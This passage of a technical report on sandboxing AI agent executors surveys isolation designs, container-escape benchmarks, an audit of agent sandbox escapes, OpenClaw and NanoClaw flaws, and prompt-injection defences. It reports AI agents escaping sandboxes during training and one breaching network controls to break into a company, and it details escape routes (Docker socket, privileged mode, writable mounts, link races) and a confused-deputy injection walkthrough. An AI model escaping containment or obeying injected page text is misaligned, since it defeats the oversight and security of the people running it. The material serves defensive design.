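Some processors provide a trusted execution environment, which keeps a virtual machine's memory secret from the operating system and hypervisor that run it. Its usual purpose is to let a customer run private software on a computer that someone else controls. *AgenTEE* (2026), an earlier design from the same research group as Airlock, places an agent, its model and outside applications in separate virtual machines protected this way, so that their owners don't have to trust each other or the device. The overhead was below 5.15% compared with ordinary processes. The design removes a hypervisor of about 300,000 lines from the trusted computing base and relies instead on about 27,000 lines of firmware.

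When the executor is untrusted, the host instead needs protection from it. Airlock uses two protected virtual machines for this, one of which holds the agent. The other, the Airlock machine, holds OpenShell's gateway and supervisor, the policies and the credentials, so it does the coordinator's job. The agent's machine can't use a disk or network device independently. It has only two channels to the Airlock machine, one for files and one for connections. When the test runner opens its file, the agent's kernel passes the request through memory that only the two machines share. The Airlock machine checks the request against the policy, reads the file from a disk it controls, and sends back the data.

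This arrangement still works if the agent takes over its own kernel, and even if the host's operating system becomes hostile. The Airlock machine also writes its records to an outside append-only ledger, so an attacker who later takes over that machine can't erase earlier entries. However, Airlock doesn't guarantee the host's safety. Removing the host from most of the agent's input and output gives the agent fewer ways to attack it, but some requests to emulated hardware still reach the host. If an attacker took over the host through one of these requests, Airlock would protect only what is inside the Airlock machine, and a user's personal files on the ordinary part of the computer would be exposed.

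The processor, its firmware and everything in the Airlock machine, including a full Linux kernel, must be correct. Abdollahi and colleagues exclude physical attacks, denial of service and misuse of services the policy allows, and concede that some covert channels remain.

In their measurements, most file operations were no more than 14% slower than direct disk access, but throughput fell 35% for small writes that had to be saved to disk immediately. Data transfer between the two machines was 51–70% slower than over an ordinary local connection. These losses mattered less in practice because agents spend most of their time waiting for the model. Across twelve tasks, each run six times with OpenClaw and GPT-6.1 Sol, the average time rose 7%, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds. The ledger added another 4%.

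Abdollahi and colleagues couldn't buy a processor with the Arm features that Airlock needs, so they measured it on a development board that imitates those features in software. They leave support for comparable Intel and AMD features to future work. A builder therefore can't yet choose Airlock for a workstation, though it is a good indication of where stronger isolation could go.

### How well models escape from containers

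*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can get out of a container. Most of the researchers work at the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests advanced models. Their benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, gives a model a command line in a container and asks it to read a file on the machine outside. That machine is itself virtual, so a successful escape does no harm.

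Each of the 18 tasks contains one known weakness. Four concern the software that manages groups of containers, eight concern the runtime and its settings, and six concern the kernel. The model is told to escape but not which weakness is present. Security professionals rated each task from 1 to 5 by how long an expert would need to solve it.

In the first results, from March 2026, models escaped far more often through careless settings than through flaws in the software. Among the easiest tasks were those where the builder had given the container excessive privileges or exposed the controls of the container software, and leading models reliably escaped in these cases. On tasks of medium difficulty, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts. These and the harder tasks included known flaws in the runtime and the kernel. No model solved a task at the two highest levels. Marchand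 and colleagues report scores by difficulty, so exact success rates for runtime and kernel flaws aren't available separately. Many attempts cost about a dollar.

The results were out of date within two months. With a larger budget for each attempt, Claude Mythos Preview solved every task at least once. It still failed 14 times, and in all 14 cases the sandbox had stopped responding, usually because the model had crashed it during an attack. On a real workstation, a failed attack on a shared kernel can freeze the whole computer, while one on a guest kernel freezes only the microVM.

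Every task in the benchmark contains a deliberate weakness, and none uses a correctly configured, fully updated container, so the results don't show that models can escape any container. The benchmark also had no monitoring and excluded escapes from the hypervisor. Even so, the designers were specialists who wanted each task to have exactly one way out, and during development models found four that they hadn't intended. Two of these used default login details that the designers had left in place. A hobbyist who sets up an agent over a weekend will probably leave more unintended ways out than these specialists did.

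Marchand and colleagues recommend treating ordinary Docker isolation as insufficient by default. They also cite NCSC advice to use a hypervisor at minimum, with a container inside it to remove unnecessary privileges.

### What stronger models change

Newer tests address the harder question of whether models can find weaknesses that nobody planted. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with no deliberate route to compromise. Both models broke into it in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The network's builders had modeled likely threats and put the design through a security review, according to the institute's full report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing,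 according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The models' safeguards against hacking were switched off, no defenders were watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

A test on a simulated network can show that a model can explore unfamiliar systems, combine several small weaknesses into an attack, and keep going for hours. An attacker inside an executor needs all of these skills. But an attack on a network can succeed through badly protected accounts, services and connections between machines without breaking the isolation of a container or microVM, so the test doesn't measure how often a model would escape from either. Measuring that would require putting the same model in a correctly configured executor of each type, with nothing else to attack, and counting how often it got out. Even if the model failed to escape many times, the result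 would apply only to the models, versions and budgets tested.

Tests against real software come somewhat closer. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that the model found and used two previously unknown flaws during an evaluation on V8, the engine that runs web page code in the Chrome browser. Like hypervisors, browser engines have had years of expert scrutiny. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the success rate on its hard challenges against real systems rose from 17% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% with GPT-6 Astra. Neither model solved any of the challenges in its top category.

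Virtual machines have also failed in practice. Abdollahi and colleagues cite cases of agents escaping them, and an October 2026 OpenAI report on agents that escaped several kinds of sandbox during training. According to Prasakis, in July 2026 an OpenAI agent found and combined several flaws to get past its network controls, reached the internet, and broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

The strength of an executor's isolation should not depend on which model it runs, because an attacker can use a stronger model elsewhere to prepare an attack, hide it in a software package, and wait for a modest local agent to install it. Safeguards on the user's model don't help against this. Safeguards on the most advanced commercial models won't help for long either if open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, catch up. The AI Security Institute found in 2025 that open-weight models were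 6 to 10 months behind the leading models. It later measured a smaller gap, but cautions that open-weight models may not match the leading models' most recent jumps.

Models can now search for new flaws at $50 an attempt, which strengthens the case against sharing a kernel with hostile code. When finding a flaw took an expert several weeks, a home user could reasonably assume that nobody would use a new one against them. That assumption is now much weaker, and the amount of code an attacker can reach matters more than how many flaws people have found in it so far. Fast updates also matter more, because a model can turn a published flaw into a working attack soon after the fix appears.

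### Mechanisms for the three executors

How strongly to isolate an executor should depend mainly on how easily an attacker can run code in it. What the executor holds matters less, because an escape from any of the three leads to the same host machine, with the same passwords and files. If strangers can influence which commands or programs run in an executor, it should have its own microVM, with container and process restrictions inside. If it can run only a few fixed programs that the builder chose, and has no network access, gVisor or a tightly restricted container is defensible. Seccomp and Landlock are lightweight enough to add everywhere, but on their own they suit only software that the builder already mostly trusts.

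The code executor needs a microVM because its work includes running unfamiliar packages. A microVM uses more memory and makes shared folders less convenient, and the user may have to restart the tests by hand after an edit. A container would be easier to use and, with careful settings and current updates, would stop many attacks. However, any package the tests download could reach every part of the host's kernel interface that the container is allowed to use.

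The web executor only fetches and summarizes pages, but if it opens them in a real browser, it runs code written by strangers. The browser's own sandbox is a useful first layer, but the two V8 flaws are a reason not to rely on it alone. This executor should have a microVM too, preferably one that the coordinator deletes after each task, since nothing in it needs to last. If the executor only downloads text and never runs a page's code, gVisor would be a reasonable substitute.

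The mail executor reads messages from strangers but has no shell, no network access and no need to install anything. An injected instruction can make it write a misleading draft, but to run code the attacker would need a flaw in one of its few programs. A restricted container or gVisor is enough for plain text. Attachments call for stronger isolation because the software that opens documents and images is complicated and has a long history of flaws. The builder can open attachments in a disposable microVM or give the mail executor a microVM as well. On a workstation with memory to spare, using microVMs for all three executors also leaves only one set of isolation software to update.

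The rule is harder to follow when a machine can't run virtual machines, as on some rented servers, or when the work rules out a Linux microVM. If the code executor has to test a native Mac application, the builder can use a second computer or a full macOS virtual machine, which needs more memory than a microVM. Seatbelt on the main machine is the most convenient option, but the agent shares a kernel with everything else on that machine.

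## Limiting mounts, sockets and launch settings

To fix the date test, the code executor needs the repository, a source of packages and a way to return its changes. The coordinator provides these when it launches the executor, usually through a few lines of configuration. A mistake in one of those lines can give an attacker control of the host, even if the kernel, runtime and hypervisor have no flaws.

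### An audit of twelve agents

The best evidence of how often this happens comes from the June 2026 audit of twelve security-testing agents by Pasquini and colleagues. They kept each tool's default settings, except that they favored the tool by switching on any optional sandbox or filter and replacing default passwords. They also assumed that the user wiped the executor after every job, which few of the tools require. The attacker controlled only the system the agent was testing. Once the attacker's code was running in an executor, the researchers looked for a way from there to the coordinator and the host machine.

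The researchers' total of ten host compromises includes three tools that had no sandbox (METATRON, nebula and xalgorix), so the attacker's code ran on the host from the start. The other nine tools had sandboxes, seven of which failed. The researchers found no reliable way out of the remaining two, Artemis and STRIX.

The seven failures varied in severity. In RedAmon, the attacker reached only the host's network. The audit's text reports full control in eight of the twelve tools, but its summary table shows nine. The difference seems to be PentestGPT, which the table marks as compromised but the audit's list of escapes omits. That leaves five sandboxed tools with a documented route to running code on the host: CAI, AIRecon, DarkMoon, PentAGI and PentestAgent.

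All five of these routes used openings that the tool's own developers had made, so none needed a flaw in Docker or the kernel.

The audit doesn't give a failure rate for agents in general, because security-testing tools need unusual privileges and a mail assistant doesn't need most of them. But some of the mistakes had nothing to do with security testing. Any developer might share a settings folder with an executor for convenience.

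Seven of the tools also had rules about which commands or targets the agent could use, and the researchers bypassed the rules in all seven. The rules applied only to commands that the model proposed, and the attacker's program could act without the model. Limits on a hijacked executor therefore have to come from how the coordinator launches it and the environment it runs in.

### Openings that undo a sound container

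A bind mount makes a host directory or file visible inside an executor. If the mount is writable, the executor can change the host's files directly, which is dangerous when host software later loads those files as code or settings. PentestAgent mounted its own settings directory this way. One file there listed helper programs for the coordinator to start, so an attacker could add an entry that would run on the host, with the user's privileges and API keys, the next time the tool started. A microVM does not prevent this, because the host itself carries out writes to a shared folder.

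It is safer to give the executor a copy of what it needs and inspect whatever comes back. For material that isn't secret, a read-only mount is a reasonable substitute. OpenClaw advises mounting SSH keys and other secrets read-only unless the agent has to change them, but this does little to protect a key, since an attacker only needs to read it. Shared settings can also expose a mount to more containers than the builder intended. OpenClaw adds the directories listed for all agents to those listed for a particular agent, and its sandboxed browser gets the same directories unless it has its own list. A folder meant for the code executor could therefore appear in the container that opens untrusted web pages.

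Access to the container daemon is worse, because a program that can send requests to Docker's daemon can start a new container with the host's whole disk mounted inside it. The daemon is a background service that normally has administrator rights. It receives requests through a socket, which appears in the file system and which a builder can mount like any file. DarkMoon put the socket in the container where the model's commands ran, and PentAGI's sample configuration exposed it by default. Mounting the socket read-only doesn't help, because a program can still send requests through it.

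No executor should have the host's socket. If the code executor's tests need to start containers, the executor can run a separate daemon inside its microVM. A University of Cambridge guide describes this arrangement in Docker's microVM product, where each sandbox has its own kernel and daemon.

Network settings can also undo a container's isolation. Many programs don't ask for a password because they accept connections only from the machine they run on. Docker normally gives a container its own network, but if a builder attaches it to the host's network instead, those programs treat the executor as local. AIRecon attached its executor to the host's network, and its coordinator had a control interface without a login, so an attacker in the executor could send it messages that looked like the user's. RedAmon did not use the host's network for its executor, but it put the executor on the same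 internal network as a service that started containers and required no login. Each executor therefore needs a network from which it can't reach the coordinator's control interfaces, and those interfaces should require a login anyway.

Linux divides administrator privileges into units called capabilities, and Docker grants a container only a few of them by default. Docker also applies the seccomp filter and, on many systems, a profile for AppArmor, a Linux feature that restricts what a program may access. A builder can turn off these protections one at a time or choose "privileged" mode, which turns them all off and grants every capability. CAI's production container ran in privileged mode, and the researchers list four independent ways to escape the container.

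Developers usually loosen these settings to make one tool work. A port scanner, for example, has to construct raw network packets. Pasquini and colleagues recommend giving such a tool a separate container with only the capabilities it needs. The model can request a scan through a narrow interface but can't run its own code in that container, and the interface omits the scanner's option to run scripts. Each extra capability exposes more of the kernel, though this doesn't always lead to an escape. STRIX granted its executor two networking capabilities and still contained it.

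The last kind of opening is a tool that runs in the coordinator's process. AIRecon ran shell commands in Docker but had another tool that ran Python code on the host, inside the coordinator. Anyone who could get the model to use that tool could run code outside the sandbox. Even a tool that only saves reports can be a risk, because if the model chooses the file name and the coordinator doesn't check it, the model may overwrite one of the coordinator's own files.

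Tools that run code or handle complicated files belong in an executor. OpenClaw applies this rule to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. While a sandbox is active, OpenClaw turns off Codex's built-in code execution and any tool servers the user has added to Codex, because they would run on the gateway's host. The user loses some features, but this is better than leaving some tools outside the sandbox.

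### Persistence after a rebuild

Deleting an executor after each job also deletes the attacker's programs, unless something the attacker wrote is stored elsewhere and loaded again later. Pasquini and colleagues distinguish two kinds of persistence. In hard persistence, the attacker changes code or settings that will run again. In soft persistence, the attacker leaves text in the agent's memory or skills, and a later session may or may not act on it. They achieved hard persistence in ten of the twelve tools they tested, soft persistence in Artemis, and neither in STRIX.

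RedAmon's executor could write to a host directory that contained the source code of its own tool servers. An attacker could add to that code, and the next executor would load the addition at startup, before the agent had done anything. PentestGPT stored its coding agent's settings in a Docker volume, which outlasts the container. The account that ran the agent's tasks could edit those settings, which can name commands to run in every session.

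A shared package cache has the same weakness. One example in OpenClaw's documentation gives a build agent a writable cache directory on the host. This saves downloads, but a hostile package could alter the cached copy of another package. A clean executor might later install the altered copy.

Soft persistence is harder to prevent. A person can approve each new skill, but an agent writes to its memory too often for someone to approve every change. Pasquini and colleagues know of no automatic check that reliably detects poisoned memory, and suggest sharing as little memory as possible between jobs. On the example workstation, the coordinator could keep separate notes for each repository, so that a false note from one project doesn't influence work on another.

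### The architecture that the audit proposes

Pasquini and colleagues propose a disposable executor that holds no secrets. It sits on its own network, and all its outside traffic goes through a proxy it can't reconfigure. Only two channels connect it to the coordinator. One carries commands in and their output back. The other carries finished files, which the coordinator copies into a dedicated directory when the model calls a transfer tool. The coordinator can inspect each file at that point or ask the user to approve it, and a shared folder allows neither. The coordinator runs as few tools as it can, and separate containers hold the tools that need special privileges.

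They see little security benefit in filtering commands or restricting files inside the executor, because it contains nothing worth protecting. That is reasonable for an executor that runs a port scan, but the code executor works on a valuable repository. On the workstation, the design therefore works only if the original repository stays outside the executor and the executor gets a copy.

Pasquini and colleagues' design also puts the coordinator in its own container, in case an attacker reaches it. This adds little protection if the coordinator starts executors through the host's Docker daemon, as OpenClaw does when its gateway runs in Docker, because anyone who controls the daemon's socket can escape the container. Pasquini and colleagues don't report building or attacking this design. They acknowledge that a hijacked executor could still misuse whatever network access it has, and that soft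 persistence remains unsolved.

### OpenClaw's unchecked sandbox settings

These limits depend on who writes the launch settings and whether anything checks them. Until February 2026, OpenClaw passed its sandbox settings to Docker unchecked. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) traces the flaw to an assumption that the settings always came from a trusted operator. A malicious plugin, an altered file or an agent that could edit the configuration might add the Docker socket or the host's network, and OpenClaw would launch the executor with that access. OSV's advisory, *GHSA-w235-x559-36mg* (2026), rates the flaw 7.7 out of 10 for severity and says a user could cause the same problem by pasting in settings from an untrusted source.

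Such settings looked normal before the fix. OpenClaw's documentation included a Docker socket in an example and advised making sensitive mounts, such as the socket, read-only. Its automated tests checked that a socket mount worked. Suwansathit and colleagues conclude that the sandbox's isolation came entirely from Docker's defaults and that nothing in OpenClaw enforced it.

Version 2026.2.15 added a 208-line module that checks the settings just before a container starts and stops the launch if one fails. The code in OpenClaw's *fix(security): harden sandbox docker config validation* rejects:

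- mounts of system directories such as `/etc`, `/proc` and `/dev`, or of the Docker socket
- mounts of any directory that contains one of these
- relative paths and named volumes, which are hard to check
- the host's network
- seccomp or AppArmor profiles set to "unconfined", meaning switched off

The module checks parent directories because a mount includes everything beneath it. If a rule blocked only `/run/docker.sock`, mounting `/run` would still expose the socket to the container. A symbolic link is a file system entry that redirects to another path, so a link in a project folder can lead to `/etc`. The module therefore checks each path's real location as well as the path as written.

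OpenClaw's first version of the check followed links in a path only if the whole path already existed. The GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's sandbox bind validation could bypass allowed-root and blocked-path checks* (2026) explains that a path could pass through a link and end in a name that didn't exist yet. The check then tested only the path's text, which looked harmless, and the path led somewhere else once something created the missing part. Since version 2026.2.24, OpenClaw has followed the links in whatever part of the path exists and then checked the resulting path.

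That version also closed a gap in the network rule. According to OSV's *GHSA-ww6v-v748-x7g9* (2026), the module had blocked the host's network but let an executor join another container's network and reach any service there. An attacker would have needed influence over trusted settings to exploit this gap. The original list of forbidden directories also left out the user's home directory, so the module would have accepted a mount of the user's SSH keys. OpenClaw now blocks the usual credential folders and checks mounts against a list of permitted directories.

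Saltzer and Schroeder's rule about listing permissions would predict these gaps. The advisory on the network flaw likewise recommends a strict allowlist of safe network modes. A coordinator that accepts only "no network" or one named network doesn't need to handle the other modes that Docker offers now or adds later.

A correct path check can still fail to protect a write if the path changes afterwards. GitLab Advisory Database's *GHSA-mj4p-rc52-m843* (2026) describes how OpenClaw's file-writing code for sandboxed agents checked the destination, then created a temporary file through a parent path that could change in the meantime, so the file could land outside the permitted directory. The remedy is to open the parent directory once, verify it, and do all further work through that open handle. The handle keeps referring to the same directory even if the path changes, which is the behavior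 that made runc's leaked descriptor dangerous.

### A service that starts containers on request

Sometimes an agent has a good reason to start containers. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models build AI agents, so the model being tested has to package its work as a container and run it. The researchers don't give the model access to the Docker socket, which they say would amount to administrator control of the host and every other container. Instead, the model writes the build instructions and its program, and a service on the host builds and starts the container.

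The service accepts only health checks, submissions, deployment requests and deployment status queries. One function in the benchmark's code creates every mount in the model's workspace, so a reviewer can find the full list in one place. The task description and any reference files are read-only. The writable mounts are the directory for the model's work and four log files, which the function mounts individually so that the other logs in the same folder stay hidden. The container the service builds has no mounts.

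This pattern lets the agent decide what runs in the container but not what the container can reach on the host. The implementation has weaknesses a builder shouldn't copy. All the containers share one network, and the finished container receives credentials for calling a model, which a hostile program could read. The build instructions are commands the agent wrote, so a stricter service would run them in a microVM. Srivastava and colleagues designed much of the isolation to keep the model from seeing the test's answers, and they don't report trying to break out of it.

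On the example workstation, a similar service could start all three executors. The coordinator would name the type of executor and, for the code executor, a repository from the user's list. The service would take everything else from a file that only the user can edit. A request would have no field for a directory, a network or an image, so a hijacked model that controlled the request still couldn't add one. Only this small service would need access to the daemon or hypervisor, and the coordinator could run with fewer privileges.

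### A launch specification for the code executor

The file might contain the following entry for the code executor.

| Setting | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | New microVM for each task, with a restricted container inside | The tests run strangers' packages, and deleting the microVM removes whatever they leave in it |
| System image | One prepared image, identified by a hash of its contents | Neither the model nor an altered download can substitute another image |
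| Repository | A copy on the microVM's own disk | The executor can't change the user's files directly |
| Other host directories | None | The task needs nothing else from the host |
| Returned work | One patch, which the coordinator collects | The user can review a list of changes more easily than a changed folder |
| Package cache | Read-only, or deleted with the microVM | A hostile package can't wait there for the next task |
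| Container daemon | None from the host; a private one in the microVM if the tests need it | The host's daemon would give the executor the whole machine |
| Network | Its own, with a route only to the package proxy and the coordinator's command channel | Services on the host and the other executors stay out of reach |
| Account and capabilities | Ordinary user, no capabilities | Running tests rarely needs either, and an attacker has less to use against the guest kernel |
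| Security profiles | Runtime's defaults; refuse to start without them | A missing profile should cause a visible failure |
| Devices | Virtual disk and network only | Each further device adds host code that the executor can attack |
| Credentials | None in files, settings or the image | An attacker could read all of them |
| Agent's tools | Shell, file reading and editing all run here | A file tool in the coordinator would bypass every other line |
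| Limits | Fixed memory, processor time, disk space and running time | A runaway test can't stop the whole computer |

The ordinary user account is the least important of these settings. Pasquini and colleagues consider it mostly irrelevant whether an executor runs commands as administrator, provided the other settings are sound. An ordinary account is still easy to use, because the prepared image can already contain the system packages that the tests need.

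The private copy will probably annoy the user most, because they can't watch the agent's edits appear in their own editor and a large repository takes time to copy. A shared folder would avoid both problems, but it would expose more than source code. A Git repository can contain hooks, which are programs that Git runs automatically when the user performs certain actions, and many projects also include editor settings that start programs. If the executor can write to these, its code may run on the host the next time the user saves their work. An ordinary Git patch doesn't include hooks, and it shows any change to an editor setting as a line that the user can question.

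A user who still wants a shared folder can share only the source directories and leave out the `.git` folder and the editor settings. The agent then can't commit its changes, so the user or the coordinator has to commit them. The user should also run the tests in the executor rather than on the host, because every edit reaches the host before anyone reviews it.

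## Passing requests and results across the boundary

When the code executor finishes, it returns a patch and a test log. The coordinator has to read both, even though an attacker who controls the executor can put anything in them. Launch settings limit what the executor can reach, but they don't affect how the coordinator handles the executor's messages.

### Channels

A coordinator and an executor can communicate through a pipe (a one-way stream, such as a program's ordinary output), a local socket (a two-way connection that stays on the machine), shared files or a database.

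| Channel | How the coordinator can identify the sender | What the channel exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Pipe | The coordinator started the executor and holds the other end | Any program in the executor can print text that looks like a message |
| Local socket | One socket for each executor | Hostile code can call a service in the coordinator as often as it likes |
| Shared files | One directory for each executor | Links, misleading file names, and files that change while the coordinator reads them |
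| Database file | One file for each executor | The same problems as shared files, and the database software has to read a file with hostile contents |

NanoClaw's *IPC system* describes an earlier version of the project's channel, in which the agent wrote each message as a small file in a directory shared with the host process. The host process identified the sender by the directory, not by the file's contents. Each container could write only to its own directory, so an agent couldn't impersonate another by putting a false name in a message.

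The current version of NanoClaw gives each session two database files, according to its *Architecture*. The host process writes to one and the container writes to the other, with two narrow exceptions, so a container that crashes can't corrupt the host's queue. However, NanoClaw gives the container write access to the folder that holds both files. The one-writer rule therefore seems to guard against accidents more than against a hostile container. A stricter design would mount the host's file read-only.

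*CVE-2026-7875* (2026), published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), describes a more serious flaw in how NanoClaw 1.2.0 and earlier handled attachments, and rates it 9.3 out of 10. The host process used message identifiers and file names supplied by the container without checking them, and it followed links in the container's outbox. A hijacked agent could make the host process read files elsewhere on the machine and, in some cases, delete whole directories. A coordinator can avoid this class of flaw by generating its own identifiers and storage names, refusing links, and checking where each path actually leads.

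A hijacked agent can also replace its inbox with a link to redirect whatever the host writes there. NanoClaw now checks that the inbox is a real directory inside the session's folder, and creates each file with an operation that fails if something with that name already exists.

### Handling a message

The coordinator can take every message from an executor through the same steps:

1. **Authenticate the sender.** The coordinator takes the executor's identity from the channel and ignores any name inside the message.
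2. **Limit the size.** It stops reading after a fixed number of bytes and limits how many messages can wait. This comes before parsing because a runaway test can produce gigabytes of log.
3. **Parse a fixed schema.** A schema lists the permitted fields and the type of each. The coordinator rejects a message that doesn't fit.
4. **Check authority.** It compares the request with what this executor may do in this session. In NanoClaw's earlier version, an ordinary group's agent could send messages only to its own chat, but the main group's agent could send them to any chat. An attacker who hijacked the main agent could therefore message everyone.
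5. **Act.** The coordinator uses the values it has already parsed and doesn't read the message again. It also records what it has done, so that a repeated message doesn't send the same email twice.
6. **Log.** It records the sender, the request and the decision where no executor can change them, and includes refusals.

These steps can confirm that a summary came from the web executor and contains text of a reasonable length, but not whether another model will follow an instruction in that text.

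### IsolateGPT

*ISOLATEGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) addressed this problem with an early hub-and-spoke design. Chat assistants had begun to support third-party apps, and a single model read every app's instructions along with the user's data. In one of the paper's demonstrations, instructions from a malicious ride-hailing app caused the model to add $10 to a competitor's fare.

IsolateGPT runs each app in its own process, called a spoke, with a separate model instance and memory. The coordinator, called the hub, contains a planner, a model that chooses the app for each request, and a memory of the user's past conversations. The hub and every spoke also have an operator, an ordinary program with no model. Only operators exchange messages across the boundary, so an injected instruction can't take over the component that controls the exchange.

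Suppose an email app needs a file from a cloud drive app. The email spoke's operator asks the hub for a function that retrieves the file, without learning which app provides it. The hub replies with the required request and response formats and a temporary identifier for the drive spoke. The email spoke fills in the request, the hub relays it, and the drive spoke's operator checks the format before its model sees the contents. The response returns the same way.

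The user has to consent to the initial inquiry, the request and the response. To help the user decide, the hub shows a warning if the exchange wasn't part of the plan it made before the app ran. Operators can check dates, whole numbers and web addresses automatically, but the user has to judge free text. The user can grant permission once, for a session or permanently, but can't grant permanent permission for actions such as sending an email or making a purchase.

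Wu and colleagues ran 1,598 attacks against IsolateGPT and a similar system without isolation. About 20% succeeded against the unprotected system. In IsolateGPT, 7.6% got as far as a permission request, and each request carried a warning. The researchers assumed users would refuse any request with a warning, but didn't test this on people. IsolateGPT also doesn't try to stop an attack within a single app, so a malicious email could still take over the email app.

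Both systems completed the researchers' tasks equally well. IsolateGPT took less than 30% longer on about three-quarters of the 103 test queries, but 42 of those queries needed no app. Where several apps had to work together, the average time rose from 25 to 49 seconds, even with every permission granted automatically. On a sample of queries, IsolateGPT cost 1.85 times as much to run.

### What later tests and systems changed

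*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports less favorable results from a later test on API-Bank, a benchmark with 52 tools. On tasks that needed two tools, IsolateGPT got 37% of the tool calls right, compared with 79% for an unprotected agent, and took more than three times as long. It also flagged 18% of these harmless tasks as attacks. The exact figures should be read with some caution because Ji and colleagues were testing a rival to their own system and had to rewrite the benchmark's conversations as single requests. The comparison is still useful because, as Rashidi found, head-to-head tests are rare.

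Ji and colleagues also found a weakness in the hub. Its planner is a model, and when they planted instructions in a database the planner consulted, the attack succeeded in about half of the cases. Even if a program without a model reliably controls the exchange of messages, this doesn't help if a model beside it reads hostile text and decides what to do next.

NanoClaw kept the separate model context for each agent and the trusted program in the middle. It replaced ordinary processes with containers and removed the planning model from the coordinator, which now routes messages by stored rules. It also made consent optional, so messages between connected agents pass freely unless the operator requires approval for that connection. Cohen describes a stricter arrangement in which the user approves both the question to a research agent and its answer. The answer arrives as plain text of limited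 length with known injection patterns removed, though this filtering is a weak defense because an attacker can use different words.

### A web page that reaches the mail executor

Suppose the user of the example workstation writes, "Find out when conference registration closes and draft an email to Marta about it."

1. The web executor fetches the conference page. An attacker has added a paragraph that tells AI assistants to copy recent correspondence into an email to an outside address.
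2. The web executor has no mailbox, so the instruction can do nothing there. However, its model includes the paragraph in the page summary.
3. The coordinator checks the result. The sender is genuine, the size is acceptable, and the summary field contains text, as the schema requires. The coordinator forwards the summary to the mail executor along with the user's request.
4. The mail executor has Marta's recent messages for this task. Its model follows the paragraph and writes a draft to the attacker that quotes them.

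This is a confused deputy attack. Text from the web executor, which has no access to mail, made the mail executor use its own access. The attacker did this without escaping from an executor. On this workstation, the coordinator sends only drafts that the user has approved, so the user can still stop the email. If the mail executor could send messages itself, it would already have sent the correspondence.

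Ji and colleagues demonstrated the same kind of attack on several multi-agent frameworks. A search agent asked a smart lock agent to unlock the front door, and the lock agent did. The attack worked both when the search agent was malicious and when a benign search agent had read an injected instruction.

One possible defense is to reduce authority along a chain of agents. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) gives a request only the tools that every agent on its path may use:

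$$T_\pi = \bigcap_{i \in \pi} T_i$$

Here $\pi$ is the path and $T_i$ is the set of tools available to agent $i$. If any agent on the path needs approval for an action, the whole path needs it too. This would stop a search agent from calling a lock agent to open the door. But in the conference example, the coordinator calls each executor separately, so the web executor isn't on the mail executor's call path. Only the web executor's text reaches the mail executor, so a defense has to restrict or track that text.

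### Typed results

The coordinator can ask the web executor for a date instead of a summary. The result then has a single field that accepts only a valid date, so it cannot carry a paragraph written by an attacker. Rashidi describes a design that converts messages between agents into a closed, structured format. In tests with hundreds of simulated attacks, the design greatly reduced the attacks' success without making the agents worse at their tasks.

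A typed field can still contain a false value. Ji and colleagues showed this with CaMeL, a defense in which one model plans the tool calls from the user's request alone and a second, isolated from the planning, processes untrusted text. A homeowner asked the system to let in their daughter, whose ID was in a recent message. The attacker's text supplied a different ID, and CaMeL gave the wrong person access without changing its plan. In the conference example, the page could supply a false closing date, but it shouldn't be able to supply the recipient, because the coordinator can take Marta's address from the user's contacts.

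Typed results are the best choice when the task needs a few facts. They don't work when the user wants an article summarized, because a summary has to be free text.

### Labels that restrict later actions

A provenance label records where a piece of data came from. The coordinator attaches the label so that an executor can't mark its own output as trustworthy. Once a model has read labeled text, anything it writes may reflect that text, so the label must also apply to the model's later output and requests.

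SEAgent, the system that Ji and colleagues built, tracks this in a graph of users, agents, tools and databases. An arrow shows information moving from one to another. The forwarded summary would produce this path:

$$\text{fetch page} \rightarrow \text{web agent} \rightarrow \text{mail agent} \rightarrow \text{create draft}$$

In SEAgent, each tool has labels for what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the action is, and whether its output is trustworthy and private. Rules allow an action, block it or ask the user. One rule blocks any path from unverified outside content to a write or execute action of moderate or high sensitivity, however many agents are in between, and doesn't depend on recognizing an injected instruction.

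On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents that handle email, banking and similar tasks, attacks succeeded 39% of the time against an unprotected agent, 0.8% against IsolateGPT and never against SEAgent. On API-Bank, SEAgent got about as many tool calls right as the unprotected agent and raised only two false alarms. Its effect on performance was less clear in a separate test with its memory component, where accuracy on two-tool tasks fell from 74% to 50%.

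The evidence on attacks between agents is much thinner. Ji and colleagues showed that SEAgent blocked the front-door attack, but they found no large benchmark for such attacks. They ran a multi-agent benchmark to measure speed and task success, but switched off the labels and rules, so the results don't show how often the rules would interrupt legitimate cooperation. They also corrected the labels by hand and wrote the rules for the kinds of attack they tested. A perfect score under those conditions is evidence that the mechanism works, but a builder's own rules could easily have gaps. SEAgent makes such gaps more dangerous because it allows any action that no rule covers, contrary to Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to list what is permitted.

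Both false alarms occurred when an agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labeling Wikipedia as trusted, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so this would stop the alarms by removing the protection against malicious edits.

The conference request has the same difficulty, since the user asked for an email based on a web page. A rule that blocks every such draft would block legitimate requests like this one. The coordinator could instead use the label to reduce the mail executor's authority. Once the executor has received web text, it could get no more messages from the mailbox and could address drafts only to people the user named.

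### Whether the model knows who is asking

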